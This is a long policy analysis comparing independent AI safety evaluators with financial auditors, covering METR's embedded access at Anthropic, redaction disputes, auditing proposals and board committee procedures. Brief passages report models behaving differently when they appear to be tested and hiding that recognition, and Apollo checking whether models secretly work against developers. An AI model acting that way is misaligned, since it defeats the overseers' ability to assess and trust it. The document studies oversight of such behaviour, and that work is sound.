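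In accountants' terms, testing a model is a direct engagement, while reviewing a risk report is closer to an attestation. But an accountant checks claims against agreed criteria, and AI safety has few such criteria. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because they do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Companies publish scores on tests of whether models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra works at METR but was writing in her own name. If she is right, an evaluator's conclusion rests heavily on judgement, and readers need to see the evidence to know how far to trust that conclusion.

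### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for reviewers. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic looks for reviewers who understand how safety tests can mislead, for example because a model behaves well only while it is being trained. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

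The policy is looser about dependence. It warns against teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 80% of its income from AI developers would arguably pass. The EU's 15% threshold for audit firms is far stricter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) is also stricter than the policy, and says evaluators should avoid both equity and financial or operational dependence.

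At Anthropic, managers pick the outside reviewers after consulting the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must approve the choice. The company gave the trust this power in April 2026, along with the power to request an external review of a risk report, in public or in private (Anthropic, 2026).

The trust's right to request a review matters because Anthropic's policy seldom requires one. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Any one of the chief executive, the board, the trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee who runs the policy) can decide that the public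 version leaves out too much. Otherwise, Anthropic is only working toward regular external review, which it calls an experiment.

The trust's approval rule covers reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports but does not mention evaluators who do other work inside the company. Anthropic wrote the rule before it gave any evaluators office space. OpenAI also chooses its own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this was a concern at both companies (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

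### Who pays

METR does not charge for its assessments. It says it relies on donations, refuses gifts made by or at the direction of frontier AI companies' employees, and earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no single company could threaten its budget.

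METR does not depend on company money, but it accepts free use of companies' models, which it needs for its tests and research. A developer could end this access or stop inviting METR back, so companies can still put pressure on METR.

Other evaluators work on more ordinary terms. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would work much like the nuclear utilities' dues to INPO. Losing Anthropic's fee would hardly hurt a firm as large as Accenture, but a small firm might have to choose between writing a frank report and keeping its biggest client.

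### What evaluators may see

In its first review for Anthropic, published in 2025, METR relied mainly on material from the company. It read an unredacted copy of a report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, and a draft critique by another Anthropic team. METR says it also received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. For a similar review in March 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

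Questioning a company works well when it is candid but much less well otherwise, because an evaluator cannot ask for a document it has no reason to suspect exists.

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers of access, which Reuters describes as follows:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some details, and the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public.
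3. Those in the third tier have access much like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can look for problems themselves instead of waiting for a manager to mention them.

METR's evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' internal design. Withholding customer data protects people who never agreed to let METR read their conversations. The exclusion for privileged material could leave a gap in oversight, because a company might have its lawyers commission a sensitive review and then keep it from the evaluators. Not knowing a model's design may make it harder to judge whether a safety method that works on that model will work on the next,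 which might be designed differently.

The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the METR team accepted binding agreements and works separately from its METR colleagues. One of Reuters' sources described further measures under discussion, such as having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The worry has some basis, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. However, the key was for publicly available models, and METR believed that nobody had reached sensitive information.

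These precautions can also limit what evaluators learn. Employees may hesitate to describe a failure while a colleague listens, and an evaluator restricted to one developer cannot tell whether that developer's practices are unusually weak. The day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and let evaluators describe limits on their access.

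A bank cannot turn away its resident examiners. Anthropic let METR in by choice, and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement.

### What evaluators may publish

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later and called for "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

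Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before already controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and chose what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports but normally removed confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

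Reuters also saw a contract that shows why the wording matters. Some contracts AI developers already use can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the proof were confidential, an evaluator might be free to conclude that a safeguard had failed but unable to explain how it knew.

OpenAI has proposed that developers and assessors agree on scope and access before testing starts, that assessors disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and that assessors control their findings. Fixing the scope early stops a company from narrowing it when the results look bad. But it also lets the company leave out an awkward subject from the start, and readers of the final report might never know.

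Under the terms announced on 15 October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. METR said its report would openly describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

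Anthropic's policy allows the company to redact its own risk reports for reasons that include legal requirements, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic commits to marking each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. External reviewers receive a copy redacted only where the law requires it or to protect the company's legal rights. They must not disclose confidential details such as a model's size and cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

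The reviewer also has to assess how much the company redacted, whether the stated reasons are convincing, and whether any redacted passage matters to a point on which the reviewer disagrees. Readers who cannot see the evidence can at least learn from the reviewer, who has seen it, whether the company hid something important. In its first review, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance.

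An evaluator that works with several developers can get better terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies saw drafts and could redact confidential information, but they had no right to approve the report. METR described its access and editorial independence as greater than in its earlier engagements. However, a company could withdraw quietly. If one with poor results did so, the remaining results would make the industry look safer than it was.

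### Who inside the company receives the findings

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the decision and report it to the board and the trust, as they did under the 2025 policy. The board and the trust now also receive the internal criticism.

Anthropic may argue that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the two executives.

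An external reviewer should receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Directors could have the report for 37 days before they read an outsider's opinion of it, and by then the company may have acted on the executives' decision. Anthropic says it will try to work toward having the external review finished before the board and trust review the report, and may later require this.

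Anthropic's policy does not specify what the board or trust must do if a reviewer disagrees with the company. It sets no deadline for them to respond and does not require managers to answer each criticism, whereas a company under an American corporate monitor must answer each one. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the check does not cover whether the resulting decisions were sound.

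### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable released model. In one section, the company argued that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, in AI or another field. It based this partly on a survey of its employees about how they used the model.

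METR (2026) reviewed this section and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found the survey too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument covered only full automation and left out the danger that a model could substantially speed up AI research before it could do the whole job.

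A small survey can establish little. Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen researchers whether the model could replace a colleague, and all 15 say no. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 18% of all its researchers could still think the answer is yes. Counting a sixteenth researcher who skipped the question as another "no" would lower the figure to 17%. The change is small but favours the company, and a reviewer who finds one such error has reason to check the other figures.

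METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. It based its agreement on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A director who read only METR's conclusion would have missed its finding that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low.

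Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report, so METR published two reviews in May 2026, one of the report as first received and one updated to reflect the planned changes. METR expected Anthropic's revised public report to match those changes in substance and promised a further review if the published version differed in ways that mattered. It also told readers to rely on the original review. METR (2026) had likewise published separate reviews of the original and 3 March versions of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

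Publishing both versions avoids the problem with the softened consultants' reports in New York. Anthropic could improve its argument after hearing METR's objections, and outsiders could still see what those objections were.

The trust's power to approve reviewers and request reviews took effect on 29 April, nine days before METR published. For later reports, trustees who were dissatisfied with the evidence could ask for another external review without waiting for managers to propose one.

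### The reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. On 20 October, METR published a review of the chapter on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that had already published a pilot review of the previous report, took the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio is in the first access tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

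On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Under the July policy, one way to cross the threshold for automated research is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. Anthropic measures progress by its models' overall capabilities. The pace must be double both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has sustained without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, the company would make two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

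METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain too. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, which an evaluator without inside access could not have measured.

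Crossing the threshold affects a model's safety measures and is also one of the two conditions that make external review compulsory. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so a lenient judgment would also relax the company's own duty to seek a review, although the trust could still request one.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

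Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He added that this assessment began before the embedded-evaluator scheme and was separate from it.

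McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable, because a public explanation of how to accelerate AI research could make the danger worse. But it would justify redacting almost any strong evidence about acceleration, and it also protects the company's commercial interest. Both reasons for redaction are weaker for Anthropic's own directors, who already owe the company a duty of confidentiality and could ask METR to take them through the unredacted version.

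### Evaluators and financial auditors compared

The first column describes the auditor of an American listed company. The OpenAI column is based mainly on what the company has told Reuters about its standard practice, and individual contracts may differ.

| | Financial auditor | METR at Anthropic | First-tier evaluators at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The audit committee | Anthropic; the trust approves reviewers of risk reports | Anthropic; the trust approves reviewers of risk reports | OpenAI |
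| Who pays | The company, in an amount the committee sets | Donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Varies; Anthropic pays some evaluators, such as Accenture | Varies; METR accepts no fee |
| Access | The company's accounting records; the auditor tells the committee about serious obstacles | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Enough for a narrow investigation | Agreed before testing |
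| Criteria | Accounting and auditing standards | METR's own methods; no settled standard | No settled standard | No settled standard |
| Publication | The auditor's opinion, in its own words | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic must approve | Evaluators control their findings |
| Redaction | The company cannot edit the opinion | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; METR can dispute them publicly | Anthropic can withhold approval | OpenAI removes confidential information; evaluators can disclose major redactions |
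| Who receives the findings | The audit committee first, in detail; investors read the opinion | The public; under the White House accord, a board committee | Anthropic; under the accord, a board committee | OpenAI; under the accord, a board committee |
| Who checks the checker | The PCAOB inspects audit firms | No equivalent inspector | No equivalent inspector | No equivalent inspector |

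## Could the audit-committee model work for AI evaluators?

Several researchers want outside checks on AI developers to work more like financial audits. Most of their proposals concern what auditors may see, who supervises them and how a company should check itself. The researchers write less about the board committee that would receive the results, although a developer could change its committee's powers without a new law.

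### The main proposals

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Its 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim, include staff of METR and Apollo Research, whose main work is evaluating AI models. Miles Brundage formerly led policy research at OpenAI and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of AI developers.

The paper defines frontier AI auditing as checking a developer's claims about safety and security and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require access to nonpublic information. Auditors should also examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest. For example, a developer may protect its public model well while its staff use a riskier version internally. BP made a similar mistake when it had an outside expert on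 refineries but none on offshore drilling.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit:

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Estimated cost | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, from the outside, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
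| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internals, full safety documents, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Several million dollars a year | The company has done no secret training run above an agreed size |
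| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, plus surprise inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | The company kept an agreement, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

At the first two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes and careless work but would probably miss deliberate deception. That matters because directors hire outsiders partly to learn whether managers are hiding something. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 with heavy investment. METR's current access at Anthropic looks close to AAL-2 but falls short of AAL-3 because METR cannot see the models' internal design.

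In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues for an internal team that is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Such a team could find safety practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and hear from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that it would slow some work down, that managers could capture it, and that it would need staff who can recognise a bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers how much technical information the team needs, whether to staff it with employees or outsiders, and how often it should report. The internal team in the White House accord could do this job if it reported to the committee rather than to the managers who run the controls.

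Rule 10A-3 requires a board committee to hire the financial auditor, but none of these proposals has one hire the outside evaluator. Under the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal, the board and relevant executives would receive the full report, but none of the paper's eight recommendations covers who on the board should choose the auditor. The closest existing arrangement is at Anthropic, where managers choose the reviewers of risk reports and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 25% on whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk, because the board had no designated risk committee. The board now has one, with two members.

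### What would an AI auditor check?

Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for AI detailed enough to do what accounting standards do for financial auditors. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results show much about how a model behaves outside the test. A committee could therefore pay for an evaluator's opinion without any agreement on what it means.

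Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by checking narrower claims. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
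2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can check the third claim largely against records of what the models did, much as an auditor checks invoices. The fourth is a prediction, so checking it takes more judgement. A company that chooses the claims can still omit an awkward one, so the committee should ask the evaluator which claims it would have added.

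AI evaluators also face a difficulty that accountants do not, because a model may behave differently when it appears to be under test. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user seemed to be. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered supposed employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder for evaluators to notice.

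Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample what models do when they do not seem to know they are being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples cannot reveal a problem before it happens. A committee needs both these samples and test results, and should give a clean test result less weight when nobody has compared it with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

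### Who may call themselves an auditor?

American accountants need a state licence to sign audit opinions, and the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Anyone can offer to evaluate an AI model, and the accord sets no qualifications. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A developer could also hire the firm that designed its controls, which section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act largely prevents in financial auditing.

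Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so strict rules on qualifications would probably bring her firm business. Accounting firms have the same interest. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link et al., 2026) encourages boards to oversee AI more actively, and its publisher, EY, sells assurance. These firms do have useful skills in testing controls, documenting evidence and managing conflicts of interest. Desai concedes that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

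The accountants' professional body (the AICPA) and a company called AIUC have begun offering a joint service. It pairs SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls over matters such as data security, with technical tests of AI agents that AIUC repeats every quarter. The service could help a business that buys or sells agents, but it is a poor fit for judging whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon.

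Brundage and colleagues want graded credentials for auditors and a nonprofit inspector modelled on the PCAOB. The inspector could send a second team to repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the credentials of firms that did bad work. No such inspector exists, but developers can be audited without one. American listed companies had compulsory audits for nearly 70 years before Congress created the PCAOB, though Enron showed what can go wrong without an inspector. Until one exists for AI, a committee can commission its own re-checks.

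### A yearly audit of a changing model

A financial auditor gives an opinion on a year that has ended, but an AI developer can change a model's filters, tools or instructions on any day. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that evaluators review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine each release and serious incident as it happens, and monitor the fastest changes automatically. Evaluators would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when any of them was no longer met.

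A schedule like this is closer to a resident bank examiner's than an accounting firm's, and it takes many people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic let METR's team in. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents and to leave important ones unread. In the same article, John Strand, the owner of another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Six people with wide access will probably learn more than visitors who see only what managers hand them, but about 65 examiners missed a $6 billion problem at JPMorgan Chase. A committee should therefore treat the team's report as a sample and ask for a list of what the team did not examine.

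Evaluators who stay with a company for years may also become less independent. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Bank regulators rotate lead examiners for this reason, and a committee could similarly write a time limit into an evaluator's contract. But so few evaluators are available that a short limit could leave the committee without a good replacement.

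### Lawsuits and withdrawn opinions

Investors can sue an accounting firm over a careless audit, and regulators can fine it or bar it from the work. AI evaluators face no comparable rules and mostly risk their reputations and contract claims. Brundage and colleagues worry that too much liability would also do harm, because evaluators have little money compared with the companies they test. Evaluators might turn down the most dangerous models, or fear a lawsuit from a developer whose shares fell after an honest finding. The paper therefore proposes legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, as long as it does not leave both the evaluator and the developer free of responsibility. American auditors already have a narrow version of this protection, because section 10A shields them from private lawsuits over their reports to the SEC. Penalties also do little if nobody checks the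 work, as Gujarat's pollution audits showed.

A financial auditor's resignation has immediate consequences. Nature's Sunshine Products lost its stock listing within days of KPMG's departure. If METR stopped working with Anthropic, Claude would stay on sale and no law would require Anthropic to replace METR. Insurers and large customers could change that by demanding an outside opinion, as Brundage suggests in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Some insurers have instead begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

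A company can write into the committee's charter that no major model goes on sale without a current opinion from an outside evaluator. Managers would then have a strong reason to prefer an evaluator who never refuses to give one, so the rule is safe only if the committee also hires the evaluator.

### Few evaluators, with many ties

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers even though it has raised the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

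If each of the accord's six signatories wanted two studies of this size a year, evaluators would need 6 × 2 × 44 = 528 weeks of work, or 12 full-time researchers working 44 weeks a year. The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal covers four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft or sabotage, and effects on users such as emotional dependence. Two studies a year of each kind for every signatory would take 48 researchers, not counting managers or anyone to repeat the tests. Money is a smaller problem than staffing, since eight AAL-1 audits a year would cost a developer $2.4 million to $4.8 million by the paper's estimates.

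Consulting firms could supply more people, but they bring business ties. Accenture, which Anthropic pays as an embedded evaluator, has also run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing this kind of overlap. Their nonprofits would gain if developers followed their advice, but the $27 million that Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, for other work suggests that they are right.

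Nonprofits have ties to the AI industry too. AVERI's donors include AIUC, which sells certification to AI businesses and two of whose staff co-wrote the paper, and employees of leading AI companies. Mother Jones notes how small the field is, citing Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is married to Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board. Nothing suggests that the marriage has affected METR's findings. Still, an accounting firm would keep an employee in that position off the client's audit, and an AI committee should ask evaluators for a list of such relationships.

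Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. In October 2026 it dismissed three employees, two of whom said publicly that they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

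Whichever account is right, employees may now be more cautious. Rule 10A-3 addresses a similar fear by requiring audit committees to set up a confidential channel for employees' complaints about accounting. An AI safety committee could set up a confidential channel for safety complaints and let evaluators refer employees to it.

### Founders and competitors

Founders or their allies hold great power over the boards of most of the accord's signatories, so directors who stopped a profitable release might soon lose their seats. Stock exchanges require listed companies to have independent audit committees, even when founders control the votes. AI safety committees lack this outside protection unless an agreement with a government provides it, as at OpenAI.

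Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, would put the decision outside the company's own board. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts. They recommend a body with funding that the company cannot take back, fixed terms, published reasons and some binding powers. They report that the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and that, by the Board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations.

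Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, but delaying a model could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. An outside body would also lack a director's legal right to see company records. It would work better as a second place to send a disputed finding than as a substitute for a committee.

Competition is a harder problem. If a careful committee delays a model and a rival releases a similar one the same week, the careful company loses customers and the public is hardly safer. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits could put the developers that adopt them at a disadvantage if others do not. Listed companies do not face this problem with financial audits, since all of them must have one. This is more a reason for common rules for developers than an argument against committees, and the accord's signatories have already agreed to write shared standards. A company acting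 alone can still expect some benefit, because a serious accident would harm it more than a short delay.

### How many hours would the committee need?

Suppose a developer releases eight significant models a year, each with 150 pages of test results, and publishes two risk reports a year. Suppose also that a director reads 20 pages of technical material an hour. A committee could replace these assumptions with its own figures.

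| Work for each member | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release: 7.5 hours of reading and a two-hour meeting | 8 | 9.5 | 76 |
| Risk report: 100 pages, a 40-page outside review and a three-hour meeting | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Quarterly meeting on controls and repairs, with preparation | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Serious incident | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Choosing evaluators and judging their work | 1 | 12 | 12 |
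| Total | | | 150 |

The committee's work would take each member 150 hours a year, or 62% of the 242 hours that directors of American public companies reported for all their board work. A member whose other duties already filled 242 hours would need 392, or nearly ten 40-hour weeks. If the company doubled its releases to 16, the committee's work would rise to 226 hours.

Reading a 15-page summary of each release instead of the full 150 pages would cut the total from 150 hours to 96. But condensed reports hid the refineries' problems from BP's directors, so the evaluator should write the summary or at least approve it. A committee of four could instead have each member read the full results for two releases and summaries for the other six, which would take about 110 hours each. Anthropic's committee has two members, who would have to divide the same eight releases between them.

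The company could also pay the chair to work one day a week, or about 370 hours a year. Few sitting chief executives could accept that, so this requirement would change who joins the committee.

### An adverse finding nine days before a release

A developer plans to release a model on 22 April 2027. The developer's published limit for a safeguard against hacking requests allows 2 successful attacks in 200 attempts. On 13 April, an outside evaluator reports 14 successful attacks. Managers think the evaluator's method was unrealistic.

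| Date | The charter says only that the committee oversees safety | The charter sets the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | The evaluator tells the safety team, its usual contact | The evaluator tells the safety team and the committee's chair, and the release is on hold until the committee decides |
| 15 April | The team disputes the method and asks for a narrower test | Managers must reply in writing, and they dispute the method |
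| 16 April | The evaluator and the team are still arguing | The chair hires a second evaluator from a list the committee approved months earlier |
| 19 April | The chief executive decides that extra monitoring is enough | The second evaluator reports 3 successful attacks in 50 attempts |
| 20 April | The directors have heard nothing | The committee questions both evaluators without managers, then hears the managers, and postpones the release |
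| 22 April | The model goes on sale | Engineers repair the safeguard |
| 6 May | Customers are using the model | A new test finds 1 success in 200, and the model goes on sale |
| 11 May | The committee's quarterly papers mention "an issue with one safeguard" | The committee asks why the company's own tests missed the fault |

In the middle column, the directors learn of the finding 28 days after the evaluator reported it and 19 days after the release. Nobody has broken the accord, which sets no deadline for reports to the committee.

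The second test is small, but it settles most of the dispute. If the safeguard really let through only 1 attack in 100, the chance of 3 or more succeeding in 50 attempts would be about 1.4%. If the second evaluator had found no successful attacks, the committee would have had a reason to doubt the first report and might have kept the original date.

The charter also needs a way to settle disagreements. If the chief executive objects, the full board could decide within two days. If it overrules the committee, it could give its reasons in writing and let the evaluator publish the finding. This resembles the process for a section 10A report, except that it doesn't end with a report to a regulator. A California developer could make the steps enforceable by putting them in its published safety framework.

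If the model would earn $30 million a week, a two-week delay would postpone $60 million of revenue and perhaps lose some of it to a competitor. The committee can lower this cost by approving a partial release, for example with the model's hacking abilities switched off.

Managers who know the rules might hand over the next model later, so that the evaluator has less time to find anything. The charter should therefore tie the release to the end of the evaluator's work. It should also guarantee a minimum number of testing days, counted from when the evaluator confirms that it has the version the company intends to sell.
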